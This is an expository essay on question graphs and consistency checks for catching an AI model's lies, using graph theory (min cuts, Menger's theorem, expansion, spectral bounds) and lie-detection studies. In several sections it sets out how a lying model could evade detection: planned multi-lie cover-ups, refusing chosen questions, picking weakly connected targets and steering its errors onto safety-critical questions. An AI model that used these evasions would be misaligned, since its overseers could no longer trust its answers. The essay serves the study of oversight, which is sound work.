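# How connected and dense must a graph of related questions be to expose a single lie?

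## What is a question graph, and why might one lie show up in it?

A question graph is a set of questions whose answers can be checked against one another. Each question is a node, and an edge joins two questions when their true answers must satisfy some rule together. The graph is useful to anyone who must rely on answers they cannot verify one at a time. People who supervise AI systems often have this problem, because a system may know more about a subject than they do. They can still ask related questions and see whether the answers are consistent. A false answer should then either conflict with the answers to neighbouring questions or require more false answers to hide it.

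Nobody has developed a specific theory of how connected and dense a question graph must be to expose a single lie. The relevant evidence comes from some theorems in graph theory, simple counting arguments, and experiments on language models. It matters which of these supports a claim, because we can't tell from a graph theorem alone how models behave.

### A lie about the capital of France

*How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses prompts with worked examples of lying to get language models to lie on request. In one example, the answerer claims that the capital of France is Madrid. Asked for famous attractions in the capital, the answerer names the Prado and the Royal Palace. The questioner then asks whether Montmartre is in the capital. The answerer notes privately that Montmartre is in Paris, the real capital, but says no to stay consistent. In a variant, the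 questioner moves on to the capital of Germany, and the answerer says Berlin, reasoning that this question is unrelated to the first.

Six questions are enough to draw the situation as a graph.

| Short name | Question | True answer | Edges to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | Which city is the capital of France? | Paris | Montmartre, Sacré-Cœur, Prado, Madrid |
| Montmartre | Is Montmartre in the capital of France? | Yes | Capital, Sacré-Cœur |
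| Sacré-Cœur | Is the Sacré-Cœur basilica in the capital of France? | Yes | Capital, Montmartre |
| Prado | Is the Prado in the capital of France? | No | Capital, Madrid |
| Madrid | Is Madrid in France? | No | Capital, Prado |
| Germany | Which city is the capital of Germany? | Berlin | none |

Each edge stands for a *relation*, a rule that the true answers to two or more questions must satisfy. Montmartre and the Sacré-Cœur are both in Paris, so the answer to the question about each should be yes exactly when the capital is Paris. The Sacré-Cœur is on Montmartre, so those two answers should also match. The Prado is in Madrid, so its answer should be yes exactly when the capital is Madrid. These four relations work in both directions, at least while the choice is between Paris and Madrid. The remaining two work in only one direction. If Madrid is the capital of France, Madrid is in France,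 but a city can be in France without being its capital. Likewise, if the Prado is in the French capital, Madrid must be in France.

The *degree* d of a question is the number of relations it takes part in. The capital question has degree 4, its four neighbours each have degree 2, and the German question has degree 0. The density of the graph is the average degree over all six questions, which is 2.

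Suppose the model answers "Madrid" to the capital question and answers the other five truthfully. Four relations fail, one for each edge at the capital question. A *contradiction* is a relation that the given answers break. It proves that at least one of the answers involved is false, but not which one. The overseer sees that all four contradictions involve the capital question, which suggests that its answer is the false one.

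The *lie set*, S, is the set of questions that the model answers falsely. So far S contains only the capital question. When the answerer in the script adds that Montmartre is not in the capital, S contains two questions. The second false answer is a *compensating lie*, which the answerer tells so that an earlier lie no longer contradicts its neighbours.

The overseer can answer some questions without relying on the model. For example, any atlas shows which country Madrid is in. Such a question is an *anchor*, and the overseer can catch a false answer to it without comparing it with other answers.

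The relations depend on facts that the overseer in this example takes as known, such as Montmartre being in Paris. An overseer who didn't know where Montmartre is would have to ask the model, which would add a seventh question. The relation would then connect three answers instead of two, and the model could lie about the location as well.

### Lies and honest mistakes

A lie differs from an error in what the answerer knows. To test for this, Pacchiardi and colleagues counted a wrong answer as a lie only if the model gets the same question right under an ordinary prompt. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) define a lie as a false statement from a model that believes it to be false, and they show how hard it is to establish what the model believes. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may still believe otherwise, but it may also have come to believe the claim, or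 have learned to say the words by reflex with no belief behind them. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to hide something, and found only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

They then trained their own models and used the models' written reasoning to confirm their hidden beliefs. On these models, three of the four lie detectors had a median balanced accuracy between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is guessing. The fourth detector, which reads the written reasoning, reached 0.82, partly because the method of confirming beliefs favoured it. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models role-play characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist, and many of the eight detectors they tested failed.

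A consistency check avoids this problem because it only compares answers, so the overseer doesn't need to know what the model believes. A model that sincerely believed Madrid was the French capital, but got everything else right, would break the same four relations as a liar. A contradiction is therefore evidence of falsehood but much weaker evidence of dishonesty. Pacchiardi and colleagues make a similar point about their attempts to talk a model out of its lies. The questioner often ended up with inconsistent answers, but a lying model can often give a reasonable explanation for them. Because the check can't distinguish honest mistakes from lies, the lie set has to include both.

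### The tangled web and its critics

The best-known statement of the intuition is an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (2008). Yudkowsky imagines handing a geologist a pebble and falsely claiming that it came from a particular beach. The geologist may notice at once that the rock is the wrong kind or not worn enough. The liar doesn't know what geologists know about pebbles, and so can't tell which other facts would need changing to support the lie. In a second example, someone falsely explains an absence as a business trip. Asked what the trip was about, they say it involved confidential negotiations with a major client. The other person is delighted and wants to call the boss to say thank you, so the liar has to claim that the boss is out of the office.

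Yudkowsky concedes that "Not all lies spin out of control", which is a more careful claim than his essay's title suggests, and he makes fun of the idea that everything is connected to everything. A penny on Earth accelerates the Moon by about 4.5 × 10⁻³¹ metres per second squared, but no astronomer could work out from the Moon whether the penny landed heads or tails. Setting aside connections too weak to detect leaves a much shorter list of noticeable ones, which form something like a network. The edges of a question graph are noticeable connections that an overseer can state and check.

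Several readers commenting on the essay thought it overstated the case. One disputed its claim that a pebble contains the laws of physics. Electromagnetic forces hold a pebble together and gravity hardly matters at that scale, so a practically identical pebble could exist under a quite different law of gravity. "It's easy to overestimate how entangled the tangled web is, too," the commenter wrote. Another pointed out that people can lie safely about their own minds, especially about their motives, since these are often vague to begin with. A third applied this to AI, arguing that if a system rewrote itself, gained a goal involving the end of humanity as a result, and denied it, no web of facts would expose the lie until the system acted on the goal.

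The pebble turned out to be a poor example. In a follow-up essay, *Dark Side Epistemology*, Yudkowsky reports a geologist's correction that most driveway pebbles come from beaches, so an expert could not tell a driveway pebble from a beach pebble, though a mountain pebble would stand out. An edge that seemed obvious to a layman was missing. The essay also argues that a fact that looks arbitrary to one person may be "nailed down by a dozen linkages" for someone who knows more. The number of edges a question has therefore depends on who draws the graph, and an overseer who knows little of a field will leave out many that an expert would include.

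The follow-up adds that someone defending a false claim can get around a consistency check by denying the rule that connects the claim to the evidence, without disputing the evidence itself. Yudkowsky's example is creationists, most of whom, he says, misstate evolutionary theory itself instead of lying about one organism after another. In the French example, the liar would agree that the capital is Madrid and that Montmartre is in the capital, then insist that Montmartre is a district of Madrid.

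Both sides seem to be describing real parts of the same web. Arithmetic is about as densely connected as any subject. In another script by Pacchiardi and colleagues, the answerer claims that 13 × 4 is 42, then that 42 is a multiple of 13, then that 42 divided by 13 is 4. But adding 13 four times gives 52, so 42 would have to equal 52, and subtracting 42 from both sides leaves 0 = 10. To keep up this lie under patient questioning, the answerer would have to lie about addition too. By contrast, a lie about a private motive may not affect the answer to any other question.

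### Failures that a model could place

Question graphs appeal to an overseer of AI because training can't guarantee that an AI never makes mistakes. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer might argue that an AI research agent is safe to use inside an AI company. The agent would learn honesty through debate, a training method in which AI systems criticise each other's answers and a human judges. Even if everything works, the argument only limits mistakes to a small fraction of cases, so the developer must also show that the setting can tolerate that many. The paper therefore restricts the argument to low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage.

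The fraction of wrong answers doesn't determine which answers will be wrong. Standard learning theory treats the remaining failures as if they were random. In the worst case for safety, according to the 2025 research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, a sufficiently advanced model "could strategically control the failures". Suppose an agent answers thousands of routine questions about code and one question about whether a safety test is sound. If its few errors are scattered among the routine answers, they waste some time. If it can choose to err on the safety question instead, the error rate is no higher, but the guarantee has not protected the answer that mattered.

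A well-connected question graph might take this freedom away. Suppose that any lie about the safety test had to produce either many contradictions or false answers to hundreds of other questions. The overseer could find the contradictions, and the hundreds of false answers might exceed the small fraction that training allows. But the model picks which question to lie about, so the average number of relations per question matters less than how well the graph covers the questions worth lying about, including the most weakly connected of them.

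### Contradictions or further lies

"Contagious" can mean that a lie might force a contradiction or that it might force more lies. In the pebble story, the lie contradicts something the geologist knows. In the business-trip conversation, every answer fits the one before it, but the number of lies grows. The French example allows both, and the answerer can reduce one by accepting more of the other. Suppose the answerer starts with the lie about the capital and then repairs the story one question at a time.

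| Latest false answer | Size of lie set | Contradictions left | Where they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital: Madrid | 1 | 4 | Capital with each of its four neighbours |
| Montmartre: no | 2 | 4 | Capital with Sacré-Cœur, Prado and Madrid; Montmartre with Sacré-Cœur |
| Sacré-Cœur: no | 3 | 2 | Capital with Prado and Madrid |
| Prado: yes | 4 | 2 | Madrid with Capital and Prado |
| Madrid: yes | 5 | 0 | none |

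The first compensating lie doesn't reduce the number of contradictions, because it fixes one relation and breaks another. By the fourth row, both remaining contradictions involve the question of whether Madrid is in France, the only one of the five connected questions with a true answer. An overseer who blamed whichever answer clashed most with the rest would therefore reject the true one. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay had warned that a lie prepared well enough makes honest people sound like liars. In the last row the whole story is false but consistent, so checking every relation in the graph would reveal no contradiction.

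The last repair fails if the overseer has an anchor, such as an atlas entry for Madrid. A model that keeps naming Madrid as the capital must then either leave at least two contradictions or give an answer that the atlas shows to be false. Lyon would have been a safer lie. It contradicts only the true answers to the Montmartre and Sacré-Cœur questions, and the model can remove both contradictions with two more lies, none of which can be checked against the atlas entry for Madrid. Whoever wrote these six questions had a particular falsehood in mind, but a model can choose a different one.

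The graph determines which combinations of lies and contradictions are possible, but which of them an overseer sees depends on how well the liar can keep later statements consistent with an earlier lie. Psychologists who study deception in children call this skill semantic leakage control. Prodan, Moldovan and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors*, gave 196 children aged 9 to 11 a trivia game in which two questions had no real answer, and left each child alone with the solutions. Of the 80 who peeked, 68 denied it. To keep up the denial, they then had to explain one of the answers differently from the explanations they had just read, and about 60% managed it. The sample is small and faced only one follow-up, but it shows that a liar can need a second lie and fail to produce it.

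Anyone who checks the right relation can see a contradiction, but a compensating lie that fits the answers around it will be found only if it falls on an anchor or the overseer audits that answer some other way.

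## What does one lie cost in contradictions or in further lies?

The contradictions or further lies that follow from one lie are easiest to count in a simplified graph. Suppose that every question has a yes-or-no answer, and that every relation links two questions whose true answers either always match or always differ. Suppose also that the model answers each question once, and the overseer uses that answer in every relation the question belongs to. Relations that hold in only one direction, and checks that sometimes go wrong, would change the count.

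### Contradictions as a boundary

In the French example, the questions about Montmartre and the Sacré-Cœur should get the same answer. The model says yes to both if it tells the truth and no to both if it lies about both, so the answers differ only if it lies about exactly one. A statement and its negation should get different answers, and lying about both swaps the answers, so they still differ. A relation therefore fails if and only if exactly one of its two answers is false.

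We can state the same fact in arithmetic by writing yes as +1 and no as −1. Each relation fixes the product of two answers, which is +1 if they should match and −1 if they should differ. A lie in one answer flips its sign and therefore the product, and a lie in the other answer flips the product back. *Synchronization over Z_2 and community detection in multiplex signed networks with constraints* (Cucuringu, 2015) uses this notation for recovering unknown signs at the nodes of a graph from their products along the edges.

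The *boundary* of a set of questions consists of the edges with exactly one end in the set. A lie set S leaves one contradiction on each edge of its boundary. If S contains a single question, all d of that question's edges are in the boundary, so the lie leaves d contradictions.

For a larger set S of lies, the number of contradictions is the sum of the degrees of the questions in S minus twice the number of relations inside S, because the sum counts each of those relations twice and none of them fails. If the model adds a lie at a question with degree d, and k of that question's relations lead to answers that are already false, the total changes by d − 2k. A compensating lie therefore reduces the total only if more than half of its relations lead to existing lies. These results follow directly from counting.

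### A cover-up with seven relations

Suppose a graph has five questions, v, a, b, c and r, and the edges v–a, v–b, v–c, a–b, b–c, a–r and c–r. The model lies about v. The overseer knows the answer to r, which makes r an anchor, so the model answers r truthfully. It can also lie about any subset of a, b and c, including none, which gives eight possible lie sets.

| False answers | Relations that fail | Contradictions |
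|---|---|---|
| v | v–a, v–b, v–c | 3 |
| v, a | v–b, v–c, a–b, a–r | 4 |
| v, b | v–a, v–c, a–b, b–c | 4 |
| v, c | v–a, v–b, b–c, c–r | 4 |
| v, a, b | v–c, b–c, a–r | 3 |
| v, b, c | v–a, a–b, c–r | 3 |
| v, a, c | v–b, a–b, b–c, a–r, c–r | 5 |
| v, a, b, c | a–r, c–r | 2 |

Adding a single compensating lie always increases the number of contradictions here. Each of a, b and c has three relations, only one of them with v, so the extra lie removes one contradiction and creates two. Lying about v, a and c is the worst choice, with five contradictions, because the true answer to b contradicts three lies and the true answer to r contradicts two. The model produces fewer contradictions than with the lone lie only if it lies about all of v, a, b and c.

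A model that changed its story one answer at a time, and kept a change only if it reduced the number of contradictions, would never find the four-lie version. It would have to plan ahead, because the versions in between have at least as many contradictions as the original lie. A liar who doesn't know all the facts that need changing, like the one with the pebble, can end up with more contradictions in this graph than one who covers up nothing.

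### Why some contradiction always remains

No further lies can remove the last two contradictions while the answer to r is true. Any path from v to r starts at a false answer and ends at a true one, so somewhere along it a false answer is next to a true one, and the relation between them fails. Every path from a lie to a truthfully answered anchor therefore contains at least one contradiction.

An overseer can therefore expose the lie in the seven-edge graph by checking only v–a and a–r, because one of the two must fail whichever answer the model gives to a. This works even if the model knows in advance which path the overseer will check. A failure proves that some answer on the path is false, but not necessarily the answer to v. If both relations hold, every answer on the path is true, including the answer to v.

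The argument holds only if every relation on the path is exact and the model gives the same answer whenever it is asked the same question. If a relation has exceptions, a failure may be one of them rather than the result of a lie. If the overseer asks about *a* in two separate conversations, the model can give the false answer in the one about *v* and the true answer in the one about *r*, and both relations will seem to hold.

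This result is somewhat deflating, because an overseer who knows the answer to r and every relation on the path can work out the answer to v without asking the model. Cucuringu notes more generally that when the edges contain no errors, one known node and a spanning tree (just enough edges to connect every node, with no loops) determine all the other nodes. So a question graph is useful when the overseer can't take this shortcut. The overseer may be able to check each step of a path but not find the path, much as a reader can follow a proof they couldn't have written. Or the relations may be looser than the exact ones assumed here.

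### The fewest contradictions a cover-up can leave

Two paths are edge-disjoint if they share no edge. Every path from v to an anchor contains a contradiction, so three edge-disjoint paths contain at least three different contradictions. Any cover-up therefore leaves at least as many contradictions as the largest number of edge-disjoint paths from v to anchors. A theorem from graph theory shows that some cover-up leaves exactly that many.

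The max-flow min-cut theorem applies to networks such as water pipes. The greatest flow from a source to a sink equals the smallest total capacity of any set of pipes whose removal cuts the sink off from the source. If every pipe has a capacity of one, this becomes the edge version of a theorem that Karl Menger proved in 1927: the largest number of paths that can connect two nodes without sharing an edge equals the smallest number of edges whose removal separates them.

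To apply the theorem, treat v as the source and merge all the anchors into one sink, which is harmless because all their answers are true. Find a smallest set of edges whose removal separates v from the sink, and remove it. Let S be every question that v can still reach. S contains v and no anchor, and its boundary consists only of edges from the removed set. If the model lies about exactly the questions in S, the contradictions number no more than those edges. This gives the bound:

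*Fewest contradictions that any cover-up can leave = largest number of edge-disjoint paths from v to the anchors ≤ d.*

The number of paths can't exceed d because each path must leave v along a different edge. In the seven-edge graph, the paths v–a–r and v–c–r are edge-disjoint, and a third is impossible because r has only two relations. The minimum is therefore 2, as in the table. Adding a relation between a and c, the only one missing among v, a, b and c, would not change the minimum. Adding one between b and r would raise it to 3, and then no cover-up would leave fewer contradictions than the lone lie.

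A dense graph can therefore still leave few contradictions. For example, 20 questions might all be related to each other, with a single edge connecting one of them to the part of the graph that contains the anchors. A lone lie about any of the other 19 leaves 19 contradictions, but a model that lies about all 20 leaves only one. The bound applies to the number of contradictions, not the number of lies. The number of lies the best cover-up needs depends on the graph's expansion.

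Standard algorithms compute minimum cuts quickly, so an overseer who has drawn the graph can find the weakly protected questions before asking any of them. A model that knows the graph can use the same algorithms to plan its story. Machine-learning researchers use minimum cuts to fill in missing labels. *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Randomized Mincuts* describes a 2001 method by Blum and Chawla that connects similar examples with edges, then uses the minimum cut that agrees with a few known labels to assign the rest. Under a certain probabilistic model of how labels arise, the result is the most probable labelling. If one of the known labels were a lie, the same calculation would return the most plausible set of labels that includes it.

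### Mirror images

Without the anchor in the seven-edge graph, the model can lie about r as well. If all five answers are false, no edge has exactly one end in the lie set, so every relation holds. The same is true of any unanchored graph of two-way relations, however dense, so consistency alone can't distinguish a model that reverses every answer from one that tells the truth.

A connected graph has no other perfect lie, because once the model has given one answer, the relations determine the rest. Cucuringu applies his methods to votes in the US Congress, where an edge records whether two senators tend to vote alike. The votes can sort the senators into two camps, but only up to a change of sign, so we need to know one senator's party to tell which camp is the Democrats. He too calls nodes whose sign is known in advance "anchors".

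One anchor is enough to reveal every lie if the overseer also checks every relation. In the four-lie version of the seven-edge story, both contradictions involve r, the anchor. The overseer knows that r is true, so a and c must be false, and so must v and b, which are consistent with them. The number of contradictions matters only to an overseer who can't check every relation or must tolerate some failures.

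If the graph is in pieces, each piece has its own mirror image and needs its own anchor. An extreme case arose in research on reading a language model's beliefs from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that searches the activations for a pattern that assigns opposite truth values to a statement and its negation. The method sorts statements into two groups but doesn't determine which group is true. To evaluate it, Burns and colleagues compared both readings with the known answers and kept the more accurate one, so the known answers served as an anchor.

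That would have been enough if the statements had formed one connected graph, but each statement was linked only to its own negation. With n such pairs there are 2ⁿ consistent sets of answers, and only one of them is entirely true. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any assignment of yes and no to the questions, however arbitrary, can satisfy the method's consistency requirement perfectly. The problem also arose in practice. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, the method's accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to chance. In many runs it had learned to detect the added word instead, with perfect accuracy.

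People can also be consistent but wrong. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) asked five annotators to read pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and judge which was more likely to be the man's. The only consistency rule was that they couldn't choose both posts in a pair. The annotators never broke it, yet they were right on only 60% of the test pairs and 53.8% of the training pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Their mistakes were honest, but a liar could have reversed the judgement on any pair without causing a contradiction. A language model trained with the paper's method reached 80% under the same rule. The rule can't explain the difference, because the annotators had always followed it.

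Burns and colleagues point out that relations among three questions can distinguish honest answers from fully reversed ones without an anchor. If two statements have opposite truth values, the honest answer to whether both are true is no. A model that reverses every answer has to say yes, which contradicts its answer that one of the statements is false. The reversed answers stay consistent only if the model also swaps the meanings of "and" and "or", and an overseer who sets the rules can refuse that.

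### Refusing to answer

The count so far assumes that the model answers every question. *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* recommends silence over lying because silence carries less risk of entanglement, but silence can also keep a lie from being exposed. Suppose the model in the seven-edge graph lies about v and b and declines to answer a and c. Then v–b is the only relation with both questions answered, and it holds. Two refusals and one compensating lie have removed every contradiction, even though r is an anchor.

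The node version of Menger's theorem covers this case. If v has no direct relation to an anchor, the minimum number of refusals needed to cut v off from the anchors equals the maximum number of paths that run from v to the anchors without sharing any question in between. In the seven-edge graph that number is 2. An overseer who counts contradictions should therefore count refusals too, because the model can otherwise avoid contradictions by refusing to answer the right questions.

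### How many contradictions to tolerate

Suppose again that the model must answer every question, and that the overseer checks all seven relations but accepts the answers if the number of contradictions stays within some limit. The limit determines how many lies the model must tell to get away with the one about v.

| Contradictions tolerated | False answers needed if r is an anchor | False answers needed with no anchor |
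|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 or 1 | no lie about v gets through | 5 |

One lie can stand without further lies if d contradictions are tolerated. If none are allowed, other answers must also be false, and without an anchor, every answer in the graph must be false.

Extra lies help an overseer who can audit answers directly, establishing the truth of a single answer by other means. Auditing one question picked at random from v, a, b and c finds a lone lie with a probability of one in four, but always finds a lie in the four-lie cover-up. An overseer with no anchors and no audits gains nothing from the extra lies, because a more complete cover-up leaves fewer contradictions to find.

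Penalties work in much the same way as limits. Suppose the model receives a penalty of x for each contradiction and y for each false answer, perhaps because of the risk of an audit. With r as an anchor, the total penalty is 3x + y for the lone lie and 2x + 4y for the full cover-up, while every other lie set in the table has a higher total than the lone lie. The full cover-up has the lower total when x is more than three times y, so raising the penalty for contradictions past that point leads the model to tell three more lies to avoid one contradiction.

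A strict limit can also flag an honest model. One honest mistake about v breaks the same three relations as a single lie about v, so any limit loose enough to allow the mistake also allows the lie.

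## What does expansion add to being connected?

In a graph of five questions, we can list every possible cover-up and count its contradictions. With 10,000 questions, the number of possible lie sets has more than 3,000 digits. A minimum cut finds the cover-up with the fewest contradictions for one lie and one choice of anchors, but an overseer usually doesn't know which question the model will lie about. A guarantee that covers every question has to come from a property of the whole graph.

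*Edge expansion* is such a property. It is the smallest ratio of boundary edges to nodes over all sets of at most half the nodes:

*h = the minimum of |∂S| / |S| over all non-empty sets S with |S| ≤ n/2.*

Here n is the number of questions, |S| is the number of questions in S, and |∂S| is the number of edges in the boundary of S. When all relations are two-way, the boundary edges are the contradictions, so a lie set of s questions produces at least h × s contradictions when s is at most n/2. The definition covers only sets of up to half the questions because a larger set has the same boundary as the questions outside it, and the set of all questions has no boundary.

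A graph is connected exactly when its edge expansion, h, is greater than zero, and the size of h measures how well connected it is. *Expander Graphs and Their Applications* (Hoory, Linial and Wigderson, 2006), the standard survey, defines a family of expanders as a sequence of ever larger graphs, all with the same degree, whose h never falls below some fixed positive number.

### How the boundary grows with the lie

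This section compares four graphs, each with 10,000 questions. The first is a ring, in which every question has two relations. Any unbroken stretch of the ring has two boundary edges, however long it is. Once the model has told one lie, it can therefore lie about each successive question along the ring without adding a contradiction.

The second is a square grid of 100 by 100, with opposite sides joined so that every question has four relations. If the lies fill a square block of s questions, the contradictions are the 4√s edges that cross its perimeter. For more than 2,500 lies, a band running round the grid leaves fewer contradictions, 200 whatever its width. Bollobás and Leader proved in 1991 that no other shape leaves fewer, and *Isoperimetry in product graphs* (2024) gives a slightly weaker inequality that holds for every graph that, like a grid, is a product of smaller graphs.

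The third graph, Graph A, has 100 clusters of 100 questions. Every question has 20 relations, nearly all of them inside its own cluster, and single links join the clusters in a ring. A single lie creates 20 contradictions. Lying about a random half of a cluster creates about 500, but lying about the whole cluster creates only two, on the links to the neighbouring clusters.

Graph B is an expander in which every question also has 20 relations. Its boundaries keep growing roughly in proportion to the lie set.

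| Graph | Relations per question | Fewest contradictions from 1 lie | From 100 lies | From 5,000 lies | Edge expansion h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.0004 |
| Square grid | 4 | 4 | 40 | 200 | 0.04 |
| Graph A (clusters) | 20 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 0.0004 |
| Graph B (expander) | 20 | 20 | at least 1,117 | at least 28,206 | at least 5.6 |

Graph A has ten times as many relations as the chain and exactly the same edge expansion.

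### One eigenvalue bounds every boundary

The figures for Graph B come from a single number that a computer can calculate from the list of relations, because there are too many sets of 5,000 questions to check them all.

The adjacency matrix of a graph has a row and a column for each question, with a 1 where two questions share a relation and a 0 everywhere else. If we assign a number to each question, multiplying by the matrix replaces each question's number with the sum of its neighbours' numbers. If every question has degree d and starts with the same number, every number becomes d times as large. That makes d an eigenvalue of the matrix, meaning a factor by which it multiplies every number in some list. The second eigenvalue, λ, is the largest such factor among lists whose numbers add up to zero.

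A list that adds up to zero has to be positive on some questions and negative on others. If λ is nearly as large as d, most neighbours must still have similar numbers, which suggests that few edges run between the positive part and the negative part. The difference d − λ, known as the spectral gap, makes this precise. For every set S in a graph where all questions have degree d,

*|∂S| ≥ (d − λ) × |S| × (n − |S|) / n.*

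Hoory and colleagues give a short proof. If S has s questions, they assign n − s to each question in S and −s to every other question, so that the numbers add up to zero. The numbers at the two ends of an edge differ by n if it is a boundary edge and are equal otherwise, so the squared differences over all edges add up to n²|∂S|. The squares of the numbers add up to ns(n − s). For any list of numbers that adds up to zero, the sum of the squared differences is at least d − λ times the sum of the squares. Dividing both sides by n² gives the bound.

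If S contains at most half the questions, (n − |S|)/n is at least one half, so S has at least (d − λ)/2 boundary edges per question. This is the left half of Cheeger's inequality:

*(d − λ)/2 ≤ h ≤ √(2d(d − λ)).*

The geometer Jeff Cheeger proved the original version for curved spaces in 1970, and others later adapted it to graphs. The right half guarantees that if the gap is tiny, some set has very few boundary edges per question. The two limits can be far apart. For the chain of 10,000 questions, the left side is about 2,000 times smaller than the true h.

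If λ is at most 2√19 (about 8.72) for Graph B, the gap is at least 11.28. Since h is at least half the gap, h is at least 5.64. By the same inequality, the gap for Graph A is at most 0.0008.

The value 2√19 is close to the best possible. A theorem of Alon and Boppana shows that when d is fixed and n is large, λ can't be much below 2√(d − 1). *Lecture Notes on Edge Universality for Random Regular Graphs* (Huang and Yau, 2026) explains a proof that about 83% of large random graphs in which every node has degree d have a second eigenvalue below 2√(d − 1). The full argument is in *Ramanujan Property and Edge Universality of Random Regular Graphs* (2024). But facts and logic, rather than chance, determine which questions bear on each other, so the proof shows that graphs like B are common but not whether the questions of any real subject form one.

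Questions in real graphs also rarely all have the same degree. The proof still works for any connected graph if we replace d − λ with the smallest positive eigenvalue of the Laplacian, a matrix with the degrees on its diagonal and −1 for each relation. But a single question with only one relation keeps that eigenvalue at about 1 or less, which weakens the bound for all the other questions.

### The cheapest lie in each graph

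Graphs A and B both have 10,000 questions and 100,000 relations, and a lone lie leaves 20 contradictions in either.

In Graph A, the model can reduce the contradictions from 20 to 2 by falsifying a whole cluster with 99 compensating lies. An anchor would prevent this only if it were inside that cluster, so the overseer would need at least one anchor in each of the 100 clusters to protect every question.

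In Graph B, two truthfully answered anchors, wherever they are, are enough to ensure that no cover-up leaves fewer contradictions than the lone lie. They limit the lie set to at most 9,998 questions. For a lie set of two questions, the eigenvalue bound gives a minimum of 11.28 × 2 × 0.9998, or about 22.6, contradictions. The bound is the same for a set of 9,998 and larger for every size in between, so any lie set of two or more questions leaves more than 22 contradictions.

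The true minimum is higher still. If no two questions share more than one relation, a pair of lies can hide at most one relation between them, which leaves 38 contradictions. The same count gives at least 38 for any set of two to 19 lies, and the eigenvalue bound guarantees at least that many for larger sets. Adding a compensating lie therefore nearly doubles the number of contradictions, from 20 to 38. The second anchor matters because, with only one, the model could lie about all 9,999 other questions and leave 20 contradictions, the same as for a single lie.

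The degree of a question determines how many contradictions a lie about it creates, and expansion stops the liar from reducing that number by telling more lies. A model that lies in Graph B can therefore minimize contradictions by telling one lie and answering everything else truthfully, which leaves 20 broken relations, all involving the false answer. This is nearly the reverse of the tangled-web picture, in which a lie in a richly connected subject keeps spreading.

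Much weaker expansion than Graph B's is enough to ensure that no cover-up produces fewer contradictions than the single lie. In any such graph of degree 20, the counting argument covers lie sets of up to 19 questions. For larger sets, a gap slightly above 1 is enough, so λ could be as high as 18.9. Even in the square grid, which expands poorly, a single lie produces four contradictions, and no larger set of lies produces fewer if the grid has an anchor. The protection depends on the number of separate paths to the anchors, and expansion guarantees many paths from every question at once.

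Stronger expansion helps when the overseer must tolerate some contradictions, because a limit on contradictions then also limits the number of lies. Suppose the overseer tolerates contradictions in 1% of all relations. In the grid that is 200 contradictions, and a model could stay within the limit while lying about half of the questions. In Graph B the limit is 1,000, and the eigenvalue bound then implies that either at most 89 answers are false or at most 89 are true. A few direct audits would soon expose the second case.

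### Where the relations are

Graph A and Graph B both have an average density of 20, so this measure can't be used to distinguish them. Adding relations to Graph A doesn't necessarily help either. Linking every question to every other in its cluster would bring the total to about 495,000 relations, nearly five times the current number. A lie about a whole cluster would still produce only two contradictions.

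A much smaller change, adding links between clusters, would work better. The overseer could give each cluster 20 links to its neighbours instead of two, with ten on each side. This would add 900 links, which the overseer could offset by dropping 900 relations inside the clusters, less than 1% of the total. Lying about a whole cluster would then leave 20 contradictions, as many as the lone lie, but would require a hundred times as many false answers.

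An overseer who adds relations by thinking of questions similar to those already listed will probably add them inside clusters. The graph will look better protected, and a lone lie will break more relations, but the cover-up that breaks the fewest relations may still break just as few.

### Small lie sets

Edge expansion (h) is a worst case over every set of up to half the graph, but the worst set may not help a model cover up a single lie. For example, two graphs can both have an h of 0.02 and a degree of about 20. In the first, two links join a cluster of 100 questions to a large expander. A model that lies about one question in the cluster can cut its contradictions from 20 to 2 by telling 99 more lies. In the second, 100 links join two expanders of 5,000 questions each. Falsifying a whole half takes 4,999 more lies and raises the contradictions from 20 to 100. If training had limited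 the model's errors to 1%, it couldn't give that many false answers anyway, and only lie sets of up to 100 questions would matter.

The relevant property is therefore small-set expansion, which *Gap Amplification for Small-Set Expansion via Random Walks* (2013) describes as measuring edge expansion "at a much finer granularity". Small sets often expand far better than h guarantees. Hoory and colleagues give the example of the d-dimensional cube, whose nodes are the strings of d zeros and ones, with an edge between any two strings that differ in one place. Its h is only 1 in every dimension, because half of the cube has one boundary edge per node. But a set of k nodes has at least k(d − log₂k) boundary edges. In the 13-dimensional cube, which has 8,192 nodes, one lie leaves 13 contradictions and two lies leave at least 24, while h alone guarantees only one and two.

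Random graphs also expand well. Hoory and colleagues prove that in almost every large graph of degree d, sufficiently small sets have at least nearly d − 2 boundary edges per node. For d = 20 that would be about 18 per question, compared with 11.3 from the eigenvalue bound. No large graph can do much better, because s connected questions have at least s − 1 relations among themselves. But the proof only covers sets up to a certain fraction of the graph, and that fraction shrinks exponentially as d grows. With 10,000 questions of degree 20, the theorem may not cover any set that matters.

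### Why it is hard to certify

Computing h exactly is co-NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it for every graph unless P = NP. Computers can find λ quickly, but λ sometimes makes a graph's expansion look worse than it is. As an example, Hoory and colleagues take an expander of low degree and connect every pair of nodes within many small, separate groups. The extra edges can't reduce any boundary, so h is at least as large as before, but the gap is now small compared with the degree. An overseer who found such a gap couldn't tell from it alone whether the graph had a real weakness.

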